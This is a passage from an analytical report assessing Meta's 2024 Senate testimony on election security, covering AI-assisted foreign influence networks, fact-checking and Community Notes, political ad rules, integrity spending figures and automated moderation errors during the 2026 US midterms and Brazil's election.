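Clegg's written statement gave examples of foreign operators using AI, but he said AI had not "impeded, so far, our ability to disrupt" their networks. That is plausible given how Meta looks for them. Fluent AI text may help a fake account pass as American, but it doesn't hide that the same people control fifty such accounts.

The claim provides little information about how many people the AI content reached or persuaded. It is also based only on the networks Meta found. If AI had helped some operators avoid detection entirely, they would be missing from Meta's evidence, and its defenses would look better than they were.

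In December, Clegg wrote that the feared risks from AI "did not materialize in a significant way" in that year's elections and that covert networks had made only "incremental" gains in productivity. The Jordan Times (2024) reported that he told journalists AI had not been a particularly effective way to evade Meta's "trip wires".

Clegg's main statistic was that AI content on elections, politics and social topics made up less than 1 percent of fact-checked misinformation during the year's major elections. Axios' *Elections dodge deepfake threat* (2024) repeated it among the key numbers. However, fact-checkers review only some posts, and AI content they don't recognize isn't counted. He also reported that Meta's image generator had refused 590,000 requests for pictures of Trump, Biden, Kamala Harris and their running mates in the month before the vote. This shows that many people wanted such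 pictures, but not how many made them with another tool.

Outside evidence mostly supports the modest version of the claim. Walker told the committee that AI had not yet brought "a sea change" in attacks, and Warner agreed that the massive AI interference people had expected had not yet appeared. The leaked files from Social Design Agency are more useful, because its staff weren't writing for Meta or the Senate. At a June 2023 meeting, they discussed making memes and cartoons with ChatGPT. Yet the cartoons that Bouchaud and colleagues traced from creation to publication came from in-house artists, who were fast enough without much help. At least three cartoons appeared in ads on the day they were made.

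The same files weaken Clegg's conclusion that the industry's existing defenses were "proving effective thus far" against AI. In Europe, those defenses were letting through Doppelganger ads that relied on false names and ordinary cartoons. AI may not have made the defenses less effective, but operators who could already get past them had less need for it.

Outsiders could test Clegg's claim properly by looking for networks on their own and checking which ones Meta had missed. If the missed networks used AI much more than the ones Meta caught, Clegg was wrong. Meta could help by publishing how long each network lasted and how many real people it reached before removal, so researchers could compare networks that used AI heavily with the rest. Clegg said Meta's teams had removed many AI-assisted campaigns "early", before they built audiences, but he gave no times or audience sizes. His finding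 applies to the tools of 2024, and he expected the field to become "increasingly adversarial".

### The numbers Warner asked for

Warner wanted the companies to release audience figures before the vote. He argued that if Americans knew how many millions of them had seen a fake Fox News page, they would be on guard even when individual fakes got through. In 2016, the count came only after the vote and ran to hundreds of millions of views. He thought companies that sold advertising by the number of "eyeballs" should be able to produce such figures. The Record's *'Iran vs. Trump, and Russia vs. Harris'* (2024) judged that the three companies had "few answers" for the committee.

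Meta's written replies to the senators' later questions begin on page 116 of the Senate Intelligence Committee's printed record. The web version omits their text, but the PDF includes it. In his public review in December, Clegg did not give the figures Warner had asked for. He said Doppelganger had "struggled to get through" before the US election and had largely stopped posting links to its websites. He also said Meta had blocked "the vast majority" of the network's attempts to target Americans in October and November before any user saw them. He did not give the number of attempts, so readers cannot tell whether only a few got through.

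The operators' plans are some evidence that Meta was a difficult target. They called Twitter the only mass platform they could then use in the United States, according to The Record's *DOJ seizes dozens of domains used in Russian influence campaigns*. But they also believed that Meta worked with the National Security Agency, so suspicion of American intelligence may have deterred them as much as Meta's enforcement did.

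DFRLab found one nontrivial audience. Doppelganger ran a site called MyPride, aimed at LGBTQ Americans, and a linked Instagram account, PrideWave, which drew followers with memes. Some of its posts had more than 500,000 views. Clegg wrote in December that most of the networks Meta removed had failed to build real audiences. One successful account is consistent with that, but it shows why Warner wanted audience figures as well as removal figures.

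Outside researchers have more difficulty counting the ads aimed at Americans. Bouchaud and colleagues could search for undeclared political ads in Europe because EU law requires a public ad library there. Clegg told the senators that Meta archives American political ads for seven years, but an ad that nobody identifies as political may never enter that archive.

Meta's threat reports had the same gap before the hearing. Bouchaud and colleagues traced the reports' coverage of Doppelganger from September 2022, when Meta described the operation without using that name, to early 2024. In 2023 the reports mostly covered fake websites, with little about the ads' content or the money behind them. The first report of 2024 showed five ads. Meta had blocked four automatically before anyone saw them and the fifth within hours, a much better record than the researchers found in their own collection of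 ads.

Russian operators also read what Meta published. Social Design Agency compared Meta's figures on misinformation in Europe with the work of local fact-checkers, and used the comparison to argue that its campaign was succeeding in France and Germany and should expand in Italy and Spain. Public reporting still helps other companies block the same domains, but operators can also use it to impress their clients.

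A year after the election, members of Congress were still asking social media companies what share of their accounts, posts and interactions probably came from bots. In a letter released by the Office of Rep. Foster (2025), they gave the companies until 10 November 2025 to answer. In an August 2026 letter from the Office of Rep. Kevin Mullin, the legislators who called Meta's approach inadequate objected to its automation of risk review. They recalled that Meta had once invited them to its headquarters to see its election "war rooms", and described that earlier effort as "both substantial and effective".

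## Fact-checking, election rules and the resources behind them

AI labels and network removals don't apply when an American posts a false claim in plain text under his own name. For such posts, Meta banned a few kinds of false claims about voting and relied on outside fact-checkers for much of the rest. It had separate rules for political advertisers.

### Voting information and political ads

Clegg wrote that Meta's ban on false claims about how, when and where to vote also covered registration and eligibility, and that Meta prohibited calls for voter fraud. These rules are fairly easy to defend, because a reviewer can check a polling date against an official notice. Claims about whether an election is honest are harder to check. Meta barred ads that questioned the legitimacy of an upcoming election or declared victory too early, but Clegg described no such ban for ordinary posts.

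Meta also spread accurate information through Voting Alerts, a free tool that state and local election offices can use to notify everyone in their area on Facebook. Clegg wrote that officials had sent more than 650 million of these alerts since 2020. The total had passed 1 billion by the time Meta (2026) set out its plans for the midterms. One voter can receive many alerts, so the totals don't show how many people the tool reached.

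At the hearing, Clegg brought up Voting Alerts when Martin Heinrich, a New Mexico Democrat, asked how the companies detected and removed threats against election workers. This was a weak answer, although his written statement did mention expanded rules against harassment. Issue One, a political reform group, sent the committee a *Written Statement for the Record* (2024) that cited Brennan Center research. In that research, 80 percent of the election officials who had received threats felt that social media had made their jobs more dangerous.

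Meta's advertising rules covered social issues as well as elections. Advertisers had to disclose who was paying. Meta archived the ads for seven years and accepted no new ones in the final week of the campaign. By September 2024 the archive had more than 15 million American entries.

Meta has kept these rules. Its *Ads about Social Issues, Elections or Politics* still requires a verified "Paid for by" disclaimer, and an online summary of its 2026 plan, *how meta is preparing for the 2026 us midterm elections*, includes the seven-year archive. The final-week ban ran from 27 October to 3 November 2026, as Hutchinson (2026) explained in *Meta outlines political ad restrictions*. An ad that had appeared at least once before the deadline could continue. The advertiser could raise the budget or pause and restart the ad, but could not change its content or target audience.

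The ban stops a campaign from buying ads for a new falsehood when its opponents have little time to respond. But a campaign that gets a misleading ad shown once on 26 October can spend heavily on it all week, and its opponent can't buy a new ad to answer it. The ban doesn't cover unpaid posts, so it would not have stopped the last-minute fake Jon Ossoff described unless somebody tried to advertise it.

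Payer disclosure has a similar gap because a campaign can pay an influencer directly to post a political message, without buying an ad from Meta. In Jackson (2026), *Bay Area Lawmakers Call Meta's Content Moderation 'Inadequate' Ahead of 2026 Midterms*, Daniel Kreiss, who studies political communication at the University of North Carolina, described a "massive political influencer economy" that the public cannot see.

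### The laptop and the laboratory

Meta's fact-checking network had nearly 100 partners, who reviewed viral stories in more than 60 languages. Meta demoted the stories they rated false. A page that repeatedly shared such stories lost much of its distribution and could no longer advertise. Clegg told Marco Rubio that the partners were independent of Meta, that an outside organization vetted them, and that he thought 11 worked in the United States.

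Clegg wrote that Meta did this "regardless of the viewpoint of the content or its author", but he left out an important exception. Mantzarlis (2026) writes in *Meta's election Community Notes caught politicians* that Meta used to forbid fact-checkers from flagging false posts by politicians. An ordinary supporter who repeated a candidate's false claim could therefore lose reach while the candidate did not.

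Rubio objected that fact-checkers judge a claim by what the authorities believe at the time, and the authorities may be wrong. He cited the lab-leak theory of Covid-19, which he said American intelligence agencies had come to consider about as likely as a natural origin. He asked what would now stop Meta from burying a similar claim if officials and fact-checkers both called it false.

Clegg replied that Meta had no expertise in epidemiology and that nobody had known how the pandemic would develop. Rubio interrupted to say he was asking about current policy. Clegg then said that Meta had learned to resist government pressure, as Mark Zuckerberg, its chief executive, had recently told the House Judiciary Committee. This answered only part of the question, because a fact-checker free from government pressure can still mistake an unsettled issue for a settled one, and Clegg described no safeguard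 against that.

Clegg had a better answer when Rubio, referring to the New York Post's story about Hunter Biden's laptop, asked whether the newspaper would lose its account again. Clegg pointed out that Meta had never removed the story or the account, and said he thought Twitter had. Meta had made the story less prominent for a few days to give fact-checkers time to look at it. They chose not to, and Meta restored the story's normal circulation. Clegg said millions of people saw it anyway. When Tom Cotton pressed him, he said that he shared Zuckerberg's regret and that Meta no longer made stories less prominent while waiting for fact-checkers.

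Meta had stopped demoting stories while they waited for a fact-check, but it still demoted them after a "false" rating. Under the new policy, the laptop story would circulate freely until a fact-checker ruled on it, then be demoted if the fact-checker trusted the 51 former intelligence officials who had cast doubt on it. Rubio asked whether fact-checkers had ever demoted the officials' letter, and Clegg said he didn't believe so.

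Giving up the temporary demotion also had a drawback, which neither Rubio nor Cotton discussed. Checking a story takes time, and a viral falsehood may reach most of its audience before anyone finishes. After the laptop affair, Meta chose to let more false stories spread rather than sometimes hold back a true one for a few days.

Cotton objected to more than timing, naming PolitiFact, a fact-checking organization, and the Southern Poverty Law Center, a civil rights group, as sources he did not consider neutral. Better procedures would not satisfy someone who distrusts the people applying them. Within four months, Meta had stopped defending its fact-checking program in the United States.

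### 40,000 people and $20 billion

Mark Warner complained that the companies were doing less than before. On 17 September 2024, the day before the hearing, he and Amy Klobuchar, the Minnesota Democrat who chaired the Senate Rules Committee, wrote to Meta, X, Alphabet, Twitch and Discord. They urged the companies to strengthen content moderation, according to Klobuchar's office. Among other things, they asked how many employees and contractors worked on election misinformation and how that compared with other recent election years, and they wanted answers by 1 October.

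At the hearing, Michael Bennet, a Colorado Democrat, asked the companies what they were spending to protect elections. He had been struck by their plans to invest $170 billion in AI over 18 months. Clegg said that about 40,000 people worked on the security and integrity of Meta's services, slightly more than before. Bennet replied that he was "deeply, deeply skeptical of the numbers", because he couldn't tell the size of the investment from a headcount, and said he was more interested in total capital expenditures. Clegg then gave him a figure that he called capital expenditures.

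| Where the figures appear | People | Money | What the money was for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta, fact sheet on the 2022 midterms | More than 40,000 | About $5 billion in 2021 | "Safety and security" |
| Clegg, written statement, 2024 | Around 40,000 | More than $20 billion since 2016 | "Teams and technology" |
| Senate Intelligence Committee, Clegg's answer to Bennet | Around 40,000, "slightly up" | About $20 billion over several years, about $5 billion of it in the last year | "Capital expenditures" |

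Capital expenditure normally means money spent on lasting assets such as buildings and servers. It doesn't cover most of the salaries of "teams", so the two descriptions of the $20 billion don't match. Clegg may have just repeated Bennet's term. But Bennet had asked about a particular kind of spending, and he probably received the general total under another name.

Neither description gives the amount for elections. Meta's figures cover all its safety and security work, and a company could keep that total steady while shrinking its election team. "Slightly up" also seems to overstate the growth, since Meta's 2022 fact sheet already claimed more than 40,000 people. Annual spending appears to have stayed at about $5 billion too. These figures offer little evidence that Meta had expanded its efforts to meet a growing threat, though they don't prove Warner's charge of cutbacks either.

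The Record reported that several senators had questioned the companies' numbers and doubted that the companies were having much effect on the foreign campaigns. In Issue One's *Congress must act promptly to protect elections and election workers*, published after the hearing, Carah Ong Whaley accused social media companies of "failing to act on their own policies", and a colleague called for laws to hold them accountable. The statement addressed the whole industry and gave no example of a rule that Meta had failed to enforce, so it is better evidence of the group's distrust than of Meta's performance.

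### From fact-checkers to Community Notes

Meta announced on 7 January 2025 that it would stop using fact-checkers in the United States, less than four months after Clegg told Rubio that the company continued to rely on them. Although Clegg had not promised to keep them, his written statement had described Meta's fact-checking network as the largest of any platform, and Zuckerberg had called the program "industry-leading" before Congress in 2021.

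Joel Kaplan, Clegg's successor, explained the decision in a post titled "More Speech and Fewer Mistakes". He argued that fact-checkers' biases affected what they chose to check, and that they had reviewed too much legitimate political debate. Rubio and Cotton had made similar arguments in September. Zuckerberg acknowledged that Meta would now catch "less bad stuff", because it was also cutting back the automated systems that scanned for rule-breaking posts.

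Politics may have played a part. Donald Trump and his allies had long accused Meta of bias against conservatives, and Zuckerberg had sought a closer relationship with Trump since the election, as Campaigns & Elections' *Meta Will Continue Banning New Political Ads Before Election Day* noted. Meta kept fact-checking partnerships in other countries, according to a letter from House members that Rep. Kevin Mullin's office released in August 2026. That makes it hard to explain the change in the United States by fact-checkers' bias alone.

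Community Notes let users add context to a post on Facebook, Instagram or Threads. Other users rate each proposed note, and Meta displays only the notes that enough raters find helpful. A note does not reduce the post's reach. This largely addresses Rubio's worry about the lab-leak theory, since a mistaken note would add a few wrong sentences to a post without hiding it. However, a false story about a candidate can also keep spreading after users have correctly identified it as false.

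The midterms on 3 November 2026 were the first nationwide American vote under the new system. Alexios Mantzarlis of Indicator used a data feed behind Meta's public dashboard to collect the notes the company displayed between 4 October and 3 November. He found 6,519, or about 210 a day. Meta reported an average of 240 a day, so he probably had most of them. He used an AI model to sort the notes by subject, checked 5 percent of its decisions by hand, and agreed with 90 percent of those.

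By this method, 1,669 notes were about US politics, roughly a quarter of the total. That is about 54 a day across three of the country's largest social networks in the last month of a national campaign. Some corrected politicians, which the professional fact-checkers had not been allowed to do, though Mantzarlis described the number of notes on politicians' posts as fairly limited. Many other notes gave opinions or unnecessary context instead of checking facts.

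Nobody outside Meta can yet say whether this was better or worse than fact-checking. Indicator's data leave out the notes that users proposed but others didn't rate highly enough, and there is no count of false posts that never got a note. The Oversight Board said in March 2026 that Meta had promised to publish data "on par" with what X releases about its own notes. The board took this to include the ratings, the history of each note and users' requests for notes. By November, Meta was publishing only a daily selection of about 40 helpful notes, and it declined to tell Mantzarlis what it planned to share.

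### The 2026 midterms

Nineteen House members wrote to Zuckerberg on 17 August 2026 about the loss of these safeguards. They asked what effect Community Notes had and how much misinformation it flagged compared with the old program. They also asked for the headcount and budget for US elections alone in 2020, 2024 and 2026, which is harder to evade than Bennet's version of the question. They set a deadline of 18 September. Meta did not respond when KQED, a San Francisco broadcaster, asked for comment on the letter, Jackson reported.

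The lawmakers had weaker evidence for their claim that the changes had caused specific harm. They wrote that white-supremacist and Holocaust-denial videos had appeared on Instagram soon afterwards and drawn millions of views before Meta slowed them. But Meta had cut automated enforcement at the same time as fact-checking, so the letter can't show which change was responsible. It also can't show whether such videos had become more common, because it included no comparison with earlier years.

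In October, four senior Democrats responsible for intelligence or elections, including Warner, wrote to technology companies about the final days of the campaign and urged them to "enhance—not reduce" their election security work, according to a news release carried by Targeted News Service. DiMolfetta (2026), in *Democrats warn tech firms of election security 'backsliding' ahead of midterms*, reported that the Democrats wanted stronger protection against false voting information, foreign influence campaigns and deceptive AI content. Warner had made similar requests in his letters on deepfakes that March.

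By then Meta was also facing the opposite complaint, that it was restricting legitimate political speech. *Meta says automation wrongly took down No Kings. It's automating more anyway* (Wallace, 2026) described several cases from the autumn. On 17 October, Meta suspended the Instagram account of No Kings, a national protest movement, during a day of action to encourage early voting. The account was down for about 90 minutes, and its administrators could not get back in for several hours.

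Andy Stone, Meta's vice president of communications, at first blamed an abnormal volume of posts, shares or comments. A day later, he gave a different explanation, that security systems had picked up a tool based on Claude, Anthropic's AI model, reading profiles and posts. Meta also blamed its systems for restrictions on a Senate candidate in Florida. *Investigate and break up Meta*, a petition by the advocacy group Demand Progress, identifies her as the Democrat Angie Nixon and says she used the suspended Instagram account to reach Latino voters. The petition treats such cases as deliberate censorship but offers no direct evidence that anyone at Meta intended them.

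These mistakes came as Meta was handing more decisions to software. By June 2026, large language models had replaced human reviewers for about half of review requests, and Meta wanted them to handle at least 90 percent in some categories by the end of the year. The company told the Financial Times that its models made 13 percent fewer errors than people and caught 10 percent more violations. Even if those figures are right, they are averages across all content and don't measure how the models perform on political accounts in the last weeks of a campaign. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a research organization, called relying mainly on crowdsourced and automated systems during an election "an untested proposition".

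Meta faced a test in Brazil at the same time, where a court could demand answers that American lawmakers writing letters could only request. President Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva's campaign accused Meta of restricting his posts and favoring his opponent, Flávio Bolsonaro. It also complained that Meta's automatic translation had changed comments calling Bolsonaro a future prisoner to call him a future president. On 15 October, the electoral court ordered equal treatment under threat of a daily fine of about $98,000.

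Meta denied favoring either man and blamed technical errors. Bolsonaro's campaign then said Meta had treated it unfairly too, which fits Meta's account better than Lula's. But the electoral prosecutor's office argued that the errors differed between the candidates and that Meta had not properly explained how its AI handled content about each of them. In its filing, Meta listed 17 measures, including a human review within two hours whenever its systems restricted a presidential campaign's advertising account. Lula won the runoff on 30 October, and by the day of the American midterms the court had not decided whether to fine Meta.
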